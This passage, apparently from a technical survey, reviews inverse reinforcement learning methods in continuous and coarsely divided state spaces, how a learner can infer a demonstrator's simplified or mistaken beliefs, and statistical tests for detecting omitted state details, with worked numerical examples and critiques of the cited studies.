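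The fourth step scores each wavelet by adding up its absolute value at every recorded visit. Suppose a wavelet equals 0.1 on half of a room's 100 sampled states and −0.1 on the other half. It scores 20 if the record contains 200 visits to the room and 0.5 if the record contains 5. This rule can leave out detail about places that the demonstrator avoids, even though the low reward there may explain her route.

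Ha and Choi tested the coarse fits on a simulated robot in a building with five groups of five rooms. They sampled 100 states per room, or 2,500 in total, with h = 0.1 and σ = 1. At level 3, with 421 bases, the value and cost functions were close to the true ones. At level 8, with 25 bases, the value function had some error and the cost function showed only preferences between groups of rooms. The paper describes the level-3 bumps as roughly matching single rooms, but 421 bases for 25 rooms is about 17 per room, so that fit could still represent differences within a room. The paper also gives the full number of bases as 3,000, which conflicts with the 2,500 sampled states.

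This test used the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy, which is equivalent to having unlimited demonstrations. The errors therefore come only from the coarse bases, and the test does not show how well the method works with sparse data. Ha and Choi also did not report a fit with added wavelets or with a different number of sampled states.

### Inference without a grid

A learner can also avoid dividing the state space, but it then needs smoothness assumptions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows why with a one-step problem in which the reward is an unknown multiple of a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If an optimal expert takes the first action in every state, any non-negative multiple fits, but if she takes the second action in just one state, only zero fits. In the worst case, the learner must query the expert in every state to find that exception,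 which is impossible in a continuous space.

Dexter and colleagues deal with this by writing the transitions and the reward as sums of smooth functions. Kamoutsi and colleagues check conditions at randomly drawn states and actions. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) examines only the neighbourhood of each demonstration.

| Method | Guarantee | Smoothness assumptions | What replaces grid error |
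|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter and colleagues | With high probability, the known policy is strictly optimal under the returned reward | Transition densities that a short series can approximate | Omitted terms, sampling error and gaps between checked points |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | With high probability, the demonstrator is nearly optimal under the returned cost | Costs and transitions that change at a limited rate | Poorly chosen basis functions, sampling error and unchecked state-action pairs |
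| Levine and Koltun | No formal error bound | Features differentiable in states and actions | Error of a quadratic approximation around each demonstration |

None of these guarantees ensures that the learner recovers the demonstrator's true reward. Guarantees for other methods can be even weaker. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) notes that convergence results for generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the expert's, do not cover the expert's reward.

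#### Orthonormal bases

Dexter and colleagues use orthonormal bases, such as scaled sines and cosines. The learner draws states at random, samples where each action leads, and estimates the coefficients of the transition density by averaging products of basis functions. It keeps the first k functions for the current state and the first k for the next state. A linear programme then finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients that makes the expert's action best by a fixed margin at every checked point.

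When the basis functions are sines and cosines, the smoothness condition bounds a sixth derivative of the transition density, taken three times in the current state and three times in the next. The number of functions needed, k, then grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks, because doubling k reduces the error from omitted terms to about a quarter.

The main theorem also requires the absolute coefficients in every row of the transition matrix to add up to at most Δ, for some Δ below 1/(2γ). This is a severe restriction. If the orthonormal basis contains a constant function, one coefficient is exactly 1, because a probability density integrates to 1. Δ is then at least 1, so the theorem applies only if γ is below ½, where a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of its value. In one experiment outside the theorem's range, with γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, Dexter and colleagues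 found that the success rate still rose with the number of samples, much as they had predicted.

Even where the theorem applies, it requires a great many samples. Suppose γ is 0.4, Δ is 1, there are three actions and ten basis functions, and the margin β is 0.1, half of which is lost to gaps between checked points. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2 trillion sampled transitions per action. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, unless the state splits into low-dimensional parts that move independently. In that case, the learner can solve each part separately and add up the rewards.

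#### Randomised linear programmes

Kamoutsi and colleagues allow continuous actions as well as continuous states. They look for a cost c and a value function u, each a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, such that

c(x,a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ −ε

for every state x and action a. The discounted total of the left side along the demonstrator's path must also be at most ε. Together, these conditions imply that the demonstrator's policy is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under the cost c. With γ = 0.99, this is 101ε.

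The learner cannot check infinitely many states and actions, so it checks a random sample and makes ε as small as possible. If costs and transitions change at a limited rate, a condition that holds at enough sampled points nearly holds everywhere. Halving the tolerance for unchecked points roughly doubles the required sample for each state or action dimension, so a problem with two state dimensions and one action dimension needs about 8 times as many points. A large ε indicates that the basis functions cannot represent a suitable cost and value function.

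To exclude trivial answers such as a constant cost, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the left side of the inequality to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. Potential shaping changes c and u together without changing the left side, so if a cost meets this requirement, all its shaped versions do too. Only the choice of basis functions and a limit on their weights restrict which shaped versions the method can return.

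The method was tested on a one-dimensional system with a quadratic cost, using nine basis functions that could represent the true cost exactly. In 1,000 repetitions, the method needed far fewer samples than the theorem requires. The test does not show how it performs when the basis functions represent the true cost poorly.

#### Local approximations around demonstrations

Levine and Koltun keep the maximum-entropy model but apply it to continuous sequences of actions. The difficult part is comparing the demonstrated sequence with every alternative. They replace the total reward with a quadratic approximation around the demonstration, which makes the probability of nearby sequences normal. If g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the approximate log-likelihood is

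½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) + a constant.

The first term favours rewards that put the demonstration close to a peak, and the second favours steep peaks. Suppose a walker takes one sideways step of 0.5 metres, and the reward for a step of u metres is −θu². The log-likelihood is then −θu² + ½ log(2θ) plus a constant, which is largest at θ = 1/(2u²) = 2. This answer is exact because the reward is already quadratic.

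The approximation does not account for distant alternatives, so if a walker passes a puddle on the left, the learner can return a reward under which the right side is much better. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage when demonstrators are only locally optimal, such as a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. The method assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed horizon. It also handles features with abrupt edges poorly, so a puddle needs a blurred boundary.

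In a simulated navigation task, Levine and Koltun's method converged to the correct policy from locally optimal demonstrations, whereas maximum-entropy inference on a grid did not and also suffered from discretisation error. Dvijotham and Todorov's method generalised poorly to places without demonstrations, because its basis functions describe the value function and put little structure on the reward. In a second task, the demonstrator controlled a robot arm with two state dimensions per link. Inference on a grid became intractable beyond two links, but Levine and Koltun's method still worked with eight.

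Their method has no spatial grid, but it still depends on the time step. For a walker who chooses her velocity directly, this dependence disappears as the step shrinks to zero if the reward penalizes squared speed and the learner makes all running rewards proportional to the step. The random variation in her path then approaches the noisy motion that linearly solvable control assumes.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, also fit a maximum-entropy cost in continuous space, but they compare the demonstrations with trajectories from an optimal-control solver. They report that this needs fewer samples than drawing trajectories at random.

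#### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In some systems, the learner can calculate the cost directly from the demonstrator's response. Suppose a walker on a straight path is x metres from its centre line and shifts sideways by u metres at each step. She minimises the undiscounted total of qx² + ru². Her best response is to correct a fixed fraction K of her distance from the centre, and solving for the costs gives

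q/r = K²/(1 − K).

If she corrects 62 per cent of the distance at each step, q and r are about equal. The calculation uses no grid, but it recovers only the ratio of q to r, because doubling both costs leaves her behaviour unchanged.

Recent work extends this idea to harder linear systems. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) formulates the inference as a convex optimisation over matrices. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) treats a continuous-time system with sudden random jumps and describes the full set of costs that produce the demonstrator's feedback rule.

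## When the demonstrator plans with fewer distinctions than the learner

So far, only the learner has merged states, while the demonstrator has planned with the full detail of her surroundings. But people often plan with less detail. For example, a walker who has never noticed the gap in a hedge plans as if the hedge were solid. If the learner's map shows the gap and the learner assumes that she knows about it, the learner can explain why she never uses the gap only by changing the reward it infers for her.

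### Value-guided construal

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. It describes a task as a set of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you", and a construal as a subset of these. A construal keeps the task's states, actions and rewards but simplifies its transitions. The person therefore ignores some of the differences between states, such as whether an obstacle blocks a square, rather than grouping the states into cells.

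She works out the best plan for her construal, then carries it out in the real task, where the things she left out still have their effects. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is the reward that her plan π_c collects in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes and effects she has to keep in mind. According to the theory, which Ho and colleagues call value-guided construal, people tend to choose construals with high values.

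Suppose a hedge blocks a walker's direct route, and each step has a reward of −1. She needs 14 steps if she plans a route around the hedge, but 20 if she overlooks it and has to turn back. A bench off to one side affects neither route.

| What she includes | Steps | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | −20 |
| The hedge | 14 | −15 |
| The bench | 20 | −21 |
| Both | 14 | −16 |

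Ho and colleagues make the probability of each construal proportional to exp(VOR/α), with α = 0.1 in their main predictions. With this value, the walker plans with the hedge alone more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

What she notices also depends on her reward. If each step lowered her reward by only 0.1, including the hedge would gain her 0.6, which is less than the penalty for keeping it in mind, so she would leave it out.

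### The maze experiments

To test the theory, Ho and colleagues asked people to steer a dot through mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles, all visible. In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles that they were more likely to include according to the theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability of inclusion. The relationship also held for 162 people who had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared after their first step.

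People might remember an obstacle just because they passed it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been in it. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence.

Two control groups took the same memory test without having planned. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and in the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered after Ho and colleagues accounted for what the control groups remembered. In another version of the experiment, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

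Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and how often a search program hit each obstacle while planning. They put all eleven into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most.

This is good evidence that people leave irrelevant details out of their plans. However, the experimenters set the goal themselves, so the results don't show whether an observer could infer it. The predictions also came from a program that evaluated all 128 subsets of obstacles in each maze, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that people do this.

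### When the demonstrator does not know the way through

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a detail missing from a demonstrator's planning can reverse the preference a learner infers. Its gridworlds contain 3-by-3 blocks of squares. Dark squares stop movement, but lighter squares, called notches, can be crossed. Some simulated demonstrators know this, while others treat every block as solid.

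The three gridworlds each have a pink goal and a yellow goal. In two of them, the pink goal can be reached only through a notch. A demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't know about notches therefore goes to pink once and to yellow twice. An observer using standard inference would assume that she could have reached pink every time, and conclude that she prefers yellow.

Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R and the transitions T̃ that the demonstrator plans with together:

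P(R, T̃ | record) ∝ P(R, T̃) × Π π(a|s; R, T̃), multiplied over the recorded steps.

Here π(a|s; R, T̃) is the soft-optimal policy of a demonstrator who has reward R and believes the transitions are T̃. Standard inference is the special case that requires T̃ to equal the true transitions.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the demonstrator prefers one goal to the other by 2, so she picks the preferred goal 88 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both. When she thinks she can reach only yellow, she always goes there. All four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at first. After one visit to pink and two to yellow, the probabilities of the four combinations are as follows.

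| Preference | Knows about notches | Probability of this record | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.013 | 1% |
| Pink | No | 0.881 | 80% |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.092 | 8% |
| Yellow | No | 0.119 | 11% |

The joint calculation gives an 81 per cent chance that she prefers pink. A learner that assumes she knows about notches considers only the first and third rows, and puts that chance at 12 per cent.

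The learner would have done better with a coarser map. If it had treated each block as a single solid cell, it would have given pink an 88 per cent chance, because its map would have matched the one the demonstrator plans with. Adding the notches to that map would have reversed the learner's correct answer.

If the reward can depend on actions, the learner may explain the demonstrator's avoidance of a notch by a low reward for trying it instead of a low reward at the goal. Suppose the far side of the notch is worth 2 more than the near side, and γ is 0.9. The demonstrator expects to be stopped, so she sees no benefit in trying the notch. If the learner fixes the values of both sides correctly but uses the true transitions in the reward identity, it gives trying the notch a reward that is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 too low, which makes her appear to dislike notches.

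Rane and colleagues tested both methods on twelve trajectories, one for each of the four combinations in each of the three gridworlds. The methods performed about equally well for demonstrators who understood notches. For the demonstrator who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, the joint method correctly inferred that pink had the higher reward, while standard inference gave yellow the higher reward with high confidence.

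They then showed the trajectories to 100 people and asked which goal each demonstrator preferred and whether she had realised she could walk through notches.

| Demonstrator | People who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

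People's average judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with standard inference's, but each correlation rests on only four points. The instructions also told participants that some demonstrators might overlook notches and that each would choose her preferred goal whenever she thought she could reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can reason from these assumptions, but not that they would think of them unprompted. The joint method's designers likewise specified in advance which detail the demonstrator might have missed.

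### A bound on the loss

How much could a learner lose by ignoring the demonstrator's construal? Rane and colleagues compare the policy learned by standard inference with the policy learned by allowing for a construal. They state that the values of these policies in the real task differ by at most

γR_max/(1 − γ)² × the largest Σ |T(s′|s,a) − T̃(s′|s,a)|,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The sum runs over next states s′, and the learner takes its largest value over all states and actions.

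With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is 18. Any policy's discounted return lies between −10 and 10, so the largest possible difference is 20. The bound therefore rules out almost nothing, even though a mismatch of 0.2 means the demonstrator misplaces only a tenth of the probability for any action.

A demonstrator who thinks a passable notch is solid assigns all the probability to the wrong outcome, so the mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180. When γ is at least ½, the bound for an unseen notch is no smaller than the largest possible difference, so it gives no useful limit in the kind of case that motivated it.

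The formula comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They call it tight, citing an example in which the loss is γ/(1 − γ) times the mismatch. For γ = 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.2, that loss is 1.8, a tenth of the bound. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach the bound.

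Their theorem also covers a different situation, in which the expert's environment really does have different transitions. The two situations can produce the same demonstrations. For example, a walker who never tries the gap in a hedge leaves the same record as one whose hedge is solid. The demonstrations differ when the expert's mistake changes what happens to her. A driver who overlooks ice still slips on it, so her record contains movements that would never happen on the road she imagines.

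Viano and colleagues propose a method that guards against the mismatch without inferring what the expert believes. During training, an imaginary opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. They recommend giving the opponent a share of the moves equal to half the mismatch, or one in ten for a mismatch of 0.2. In their gridworlds, this method outperformed standard inference as the mismatch grew, but sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small. The method aims for a policy that performs well, so it doesn't identify the right reward.

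### Inferring what a driver overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn the problem round. They assume that the learner knows the reward and ask what the demonstrator tends to overlook. In their model, a construal is the set of objects that a driver pays attention to. She chooses it with probability proportional to

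exp(VOR(C) + Σ λᵢnᵢ(C)), summed over the types of object i,

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the construal C. A negative λ for ice means that she tends to ignore ice, perhaps because she learned to drive somewhere warm.

The first tests use a small grid. The driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice itself has no penalty, but a car on ice has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. In the example, a driver who considers everything avoids both ice patches. A driver with λ = −10 for ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second. With λ = −100, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

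The formula explains the difference. If she loses L on average by overlooking a patch, including it changes the exponent by L − 1 + λ. She therefore tends to notice patches for which L is more than 11 when λ = −10, and more than 101 when λ = −100.

To estimate λ, the learner calculates how probable the recorded drive would be under each construal, multiplies each probability by the probability that the driver chooses that construal, and adds the results. It then picks the λ that makes this total largest. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives for each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately.

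The weight is harder to infer from parked cars because ignoring one can lose so much reward. A driver who hits one loses 100 and also misses the 100 for reaching the goal. If a car is directly in her way, she will notice it for any weight between −50 and 50, so her behaviour is the same across that range. If the car is well out of her way, she drives the same whether she notices it or not. Her behaviour can therefore reveal the weight only in cases between these two.

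Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inference could explain such a driver with an unusual reward. They generated 100 drives with λ = −10 for ice and gave the standard method the true reward. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and could adjust the discount factor and the randomness of the choices. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also used mostly the first of the two patches between the cones, whereas the original driver used both about equally often.

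This comparison is limited because the researchers looked for a scenario where standard inference would fail and allowed it only two bonuses. A reward that could vary freely with position and action would match how often the driver took each action at each position, as long as she sometimes took every one. It would still miss the link between her choices at different patches. She chooses one construal for the whole drive, so what she does at the first patch indicates what she will do at the second, whereas a soft-optimal driver's choice depends only on her current position.

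Finally, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulated 215 drivers, each of which paid attention to one other vehicle at a time according to its direction and movement. The method reliably recovered the three weights from 80 drives per simulated driver, about 12 minutes of driving. The surrounding cars followed recorded human routes, but the simulated drivers fitted the method's assumptions exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but not that it would work for human drivers. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the reward at the same time as the weights for future work.

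### Inferring believed dynamics

A person's model of a task can also include everything relevant but be wrong about how it works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer a person's beliefs about transitions from their actions in tasks with known rewards. Their method looks for transitions T̃ under which those actions are soft-optimal. It fits a Q-function for each task and penalizes violations of the soft value equations under T̃. The Q-functions differ between tasks because the rewards do, but all tasks share T̃.

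Watching someone head for only one target is not enough to identify her beliefs about what her actions do, because the learner can explain any actions by supposing that she expects them to take her straight there. A second target makes this harder, because the same beliefs must also explain actions aimed somewhere else. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs so that she expects each action to have the effect of some real action. For example, she may think that "left" moves her down, but not that it carries her across the map.

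They tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with simulated users who had mixed up the controls. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training targets. The restriction helped when a user had mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, but its effects varied when the mix-up differed from place to place. In another test, the method correctly inferred that a simulated user thought the arrow keys set her speed, when they actually set her acceleration.

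Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to recover unknown rewards on the grid. Maximum-entropy inference failed when they assumed the user understood the controls, but it found accurate rewards when they supplied the beliefs inferred from the known tasks. A variant of the algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. That early paper sets out the problem of finding the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics together.

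Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance. The inferred beliefs described a slower game than the real one, which fits the researchers' observation that people played as if gravity were weaker. The assistance program calculated where a player's action would have taken the craft if these beliefs were true, then chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real game.

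With assistance, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, so some of the benefit may have come from having more time to react. Slow reactions could also make players look as if they believed the game was slower than it was. Nobody knows what the players believed, and the study did not test whether the method could infer an unknown goal from their play.

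### How reward and belief trade off

The main objection to inferring rewards and beliefs together is that a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Suppose a walker chooses between two doors, one leading to a garden and the other to a yard, and the walk ends there. She takes the left door 88 per cent of the time, so she prefers it by 2. If she believes that the left door leads to the garden with probability q, and the right door with probability 1 − q, the garden must be worth

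D = 2/(2q − 1)

more to her than the yard. As q approaches ½, D grows without limit. Below ½ it becomes negative, because she must then dislike the garden and be trying to avoid it. Every row of this table fits her choices equally well. The last column shows what she would do if someone added a reward of 2 for reaching the garden.

| Believed chance that left leads to the garden | Value of the garden over the yard | Left choices after adding 2 to the garden |
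|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 98% |
| 75% | 4 | 95% |
| 55% | 20 | 90% |
| 25% | −4 | 73% |
| 0% | −2 | 50% |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the objection. They call the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour her planner. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy, because her planner might produce the observed policy whatever her reward is. Seeing her in more environments does not necessarily help. If her true reward is the negative of the one she seems to have, and her planner always minimises reward, she behaves in every environment as if she were maximising the apparent reward.

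Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Describing a planner that ignores the reward takes a program only slightly longer than describing the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases takes a much longer one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed explanation either. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observing their behaviour.

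The methods in this section make such assumptions. They assume people plan soft-optimally with a possibly mistaken picture of the task, which excludes planners that ignore the reward. Limiting the possible mistakes excludes more. If the walker either knows where the doors lead or has no idea, only the first row of the table remains possible, because if she had no idea, she would choose each door half the time. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a softer limit, a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are, and reports that the learned policy performed robustly when the prior treated the expert as highly accurate. In the door example, such a prior favours the first row, which is right only if the walker knows where the doors lead.

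The maze studies support a prior that favours simple construals, but this prior can mislead a learner when the demonstrator lacks knowledge. Suppose someone prefers the pink goal by 2, and keeping a notch in mind reduces her utility by 1. Noticing the notch then gives her a net gain of 1, so with α = 0.1 the theory of Ho and colleagues predicts that she almost certainly notices it. If she goes to yellow, a learner that relied on this prediction would conclude that she doesn't want pink, which is the mistake that joint inference was meant to avoid. The theory calculates a construal's value from the real transitions, so it suits people who know that notches are open and choose whether to think about them, but not people who have never learned that notches are open.

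### Separating "did not see it" from "did not want it"

More records of the same situation may not resolve the question. If the pink goal is always behind a notch, a demonstrator who doesn't know about notches goes to yellow every time, whatever she prefers. The learner needs observations for which the two explanations predict different results:

| Observation | She did not see the gap | She saw it but did not want what lies beyond |
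|---|---|---|
| The goal is accessible only through the gap | She goes elsewhere | She goes elsewhere |
| The same goal also has an open path | She goes to it if she wants it | She still goes elsewhere |
| The gap is a shortcut to somewhere she is known to want to go | She takes the long way round | She takes the shortcut |
| Someone shows her the gap | She starts using it if she wants the goal | She carries on as before |
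| Someone tests her memory of the gap afterwards | She does no better than chance | She usually remembers it |

The open path reveals her preference without requiring any knowledge of the gap. In the calculation with the pink and yellow goals, that one visit to pink provides most of the evidence. Without it, two visits to yellow would lower the chance that she prefers pink from the learner's initial 50 per cent to 36 per cent.

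The shortcut instead tests her knowledge, as the known tasks are meant to do in Reddy and colleagues' method. Adding a known reward can do the same when she has a choice of doors. If adding 2 to the garden raises her left choices to 98 per cent, she believes that the left door leads there, whereas a fall to 50 per cent means she believes the right door does. This works only if the learner knows how much she values the added reward and her choices are no more random than before.

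These tests assume that she acts on the same knowledge throughout. If she discovers the gap halfway through the record, the learner should analyse the earlier and later parts separately. She may also detour for another reason, such as thorns in the gap that aren't on the learner's map.

Asking the demonstrator directly is often easier. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. One question could distinguish them from people who don't want the money. The learner should ask after recording the behaviour, because asking about the gap tells her it exists. It should then keep recording, because what she does once she knows about the gap is better evidence of what she wants than her earlier detours.

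## Testing whether the states omit something the demonstrator acts on

A demonstrator can mislead the learner by overlooking details of the learner's map or by responding to details that the learner's cells leave out. The tests that can reveal these omitted details depend on what was recorded. If the learner kept the fine states, it can check whether the demonstrator acts differently within a cell. If it kept only the cells, it can check whether earlier cells help predict the demonstrator's next action. If nobody recorded the relevant detail, the learner can only notice that its rewards explain the behaviour badly.

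### Does position within the cell predict the action?

Suppose the learner has 25 visits to each half of the fountain cell. The walker turned left on 22 visits to the north half (88 per cent) and 3 visits to the south half (12 per cent). The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 25) = 0.092,

so the gap of 0.76 is about eight standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. The record for the whole cell shows 25 left turns out of 50 and gives no hint of this.

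Detecting smaller differences takes more data. The learner needs about 325 visits to each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 65 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

The result also depends on where the learner divides the cell. East and west halves would each show 50 per cent left turns at the fountain, because each contains as much of the north side as of the south. To avoid choosing a dividing line, the learner can fit one model that predicts the action from the cell alone and another that also uses the exact position, then compare them on held-out trajectories. At the fountain, the first model assigns each recorded turn a probability of 50 per cent. Adding the position raises the geometric mean of these probabilities to 69 per cent.

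With 100 cells and a 5 per cent threshold, about five cells will fail the test by chance even if position never matters. Dividing the threshold by the number of cells keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent, and the gap at the fountain is easily significant even at that stricter threshold.

If a cell fails, the learner can split it where the behaviour changes. It should then check the split on fresh trajectories, because a boundary fitted to one dataset will look better on that dataset than it really is.

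### Does position predict the next cell?

States that pass the action test can still have different dynamics. Suppose a left turn leads to a bench from the north half of a cell and to a pond from the south half. Each has a discounted value of 2 to the walker, and a right turn leads to nothing of value. She turns left 88 per cent of the time in both halves, so her position within the cell does not predict her action.

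The coarse model gives a left turn an even chance of reaching the bench or the pond. Fitting it therefore recovers only the average of their values, which is 2, and a bench worth 4 with a pond worth 0 would fit just as well. Even with the correct values, the coarse model makes wrong predictions when the environment changes. If someone removes the bench, the walker will turn left 50 per cent of the time in the north half and 88 per cent in the south, but the model predicts 73 per cent throughout.

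To find such cells, the learner compares where each action leads from different parts of a cell. Pooling the actions would cause false alarms. If every left turn at the fountain leads to a lawn and every right turn to a gate, a walker who turns left on 88 per cent of her visits to the north half and 12 per cent of her visits to the south will reach the lawn more often from the north, even though each turn leads to the same place from anywhere in the cell.

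Rare actions are hard to check. With 25 visits to each half and 12 per cent right turns, the learner has about three right turns per half, too few for a useful comparison. If it has a model of the fine transitions, it should calculate the differences from that instead of estimating them from the record.

With a large enough record, a test will reject exact equality almost everywhere in a continuous space, so the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance. In an earlier example, an error of 0.05 in a transition probability shifted the inferred reward by 0.45, while an error of 0.01 would have shifted it by 0.09.

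Splitting one cell can make its neighbours fail a test, as in the corridor with the wet floor, so the learner should repeat both tests after each round of splits.

### Do earlier cells predict the action?

A learner that kept only cells can test whether the demonstrator's earlier cells and actions help predict her next action. If the coarse model is right, they should not help. When the walker made two turns before changing sides of the fountain, her first turn did help predict her second (85 against 34 per cent left turns). With 100 pairs of turns, this gap is more than five standard errors.

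A cell can pass this test and still mix different preferences. If the walker moved to a random side between her two turns, the first turn would give no information about where she made the second.

The same idea applies to transitions. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test whether earlier states and actions help predict the next state once the present state and action are known. They fit one model that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another that predicts the previous state and action. If the process is Markov, the two models' errors are uncorrelated. The test applies this check to many randomly chosen sine and cosine functions of the states, so it can detect changes in the whole distribution as well as in the average.

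The average product of the errors is zero under the Markov property even if one of the two models is wrong. But if the forward model is the wrong one, this also requires the demonstrator's actions to depend only on the present state. A learner whose action test has already failed should therefore treat the p-values with caution.

When the test rejects the Markov property, Shi and colleagues add the previous time step to the state and test again. They applied this to eight weeks of hourly data on glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values for states covering one, two, three and four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 they chose four hours. A treatment policy based on four hours had an estimated value of −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The estimates for all lengths from two to ten hours lay between −52.6 and −65.1,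 so with only six patients the evidence for using more than one hour is much stronger than the evidence for using exactly four.

Sometimes no fixed amount of history is enough to make the states Markov. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger at the correct door with probability 0.7. The next sound comes from the left 64 per cent of the time after two sounds from the left, but 50 per cent of the time after a sound from the right followed by one from the left. Every earlier sound adds some information about where the tiger is. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost every setting, at a significance level of 10 per cent. When they added the tiger's position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance.

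A history test can fail for reasons other than cells that are too coarse. The walker may be on an errand, so her earlier moves show where she is going. She may discover a gap in a hedge halfway through the record and act differently afterwards. Errors in the position readings can also make the test fail, because earlier cells then help to show which cell she is really in. Habits and differences between demonstrators can have the same effect.

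### Human and robot representations

Finer states don't help if the sensors never captured what the demonstrator responds to. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a mismatch between two representations of the same situation. The person reduces what she observes to φ_H, which contains what matters to her for the task, and the robot reduces its sensor readings to φ_R. She acts on φ_H, but the robot interprets her actions as if she had acted on φ_R.

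They list four requirements for the robot's representation. It should contain everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take little human effort to learn, and be understandable to people. They measure alignment by

−min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R),

where the sum runs over situations. F is a linear map that tries to reconstruct the person's representation from the robot's, and λ sets the penalty for extra dimensions. The map is linear because a person's representation that only a complicated function could recover would take too much data to learn.

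The formula applies to cells if φ_R has one dimension per cell, equal to 1 inside that cell and 0 elsewhere. Suppose four courtyard squares form one cell, and the walker's representation is 1 for the square with the puddle and 0 for the other three. The best reconstruction gives every square ¼, with a total squared error of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Giving the puddle its own cell removes this error and adds one dimension, so it improves alignment if λ is below 0.75. Splitting the remaining three squares would add dimensions without reducing the error.

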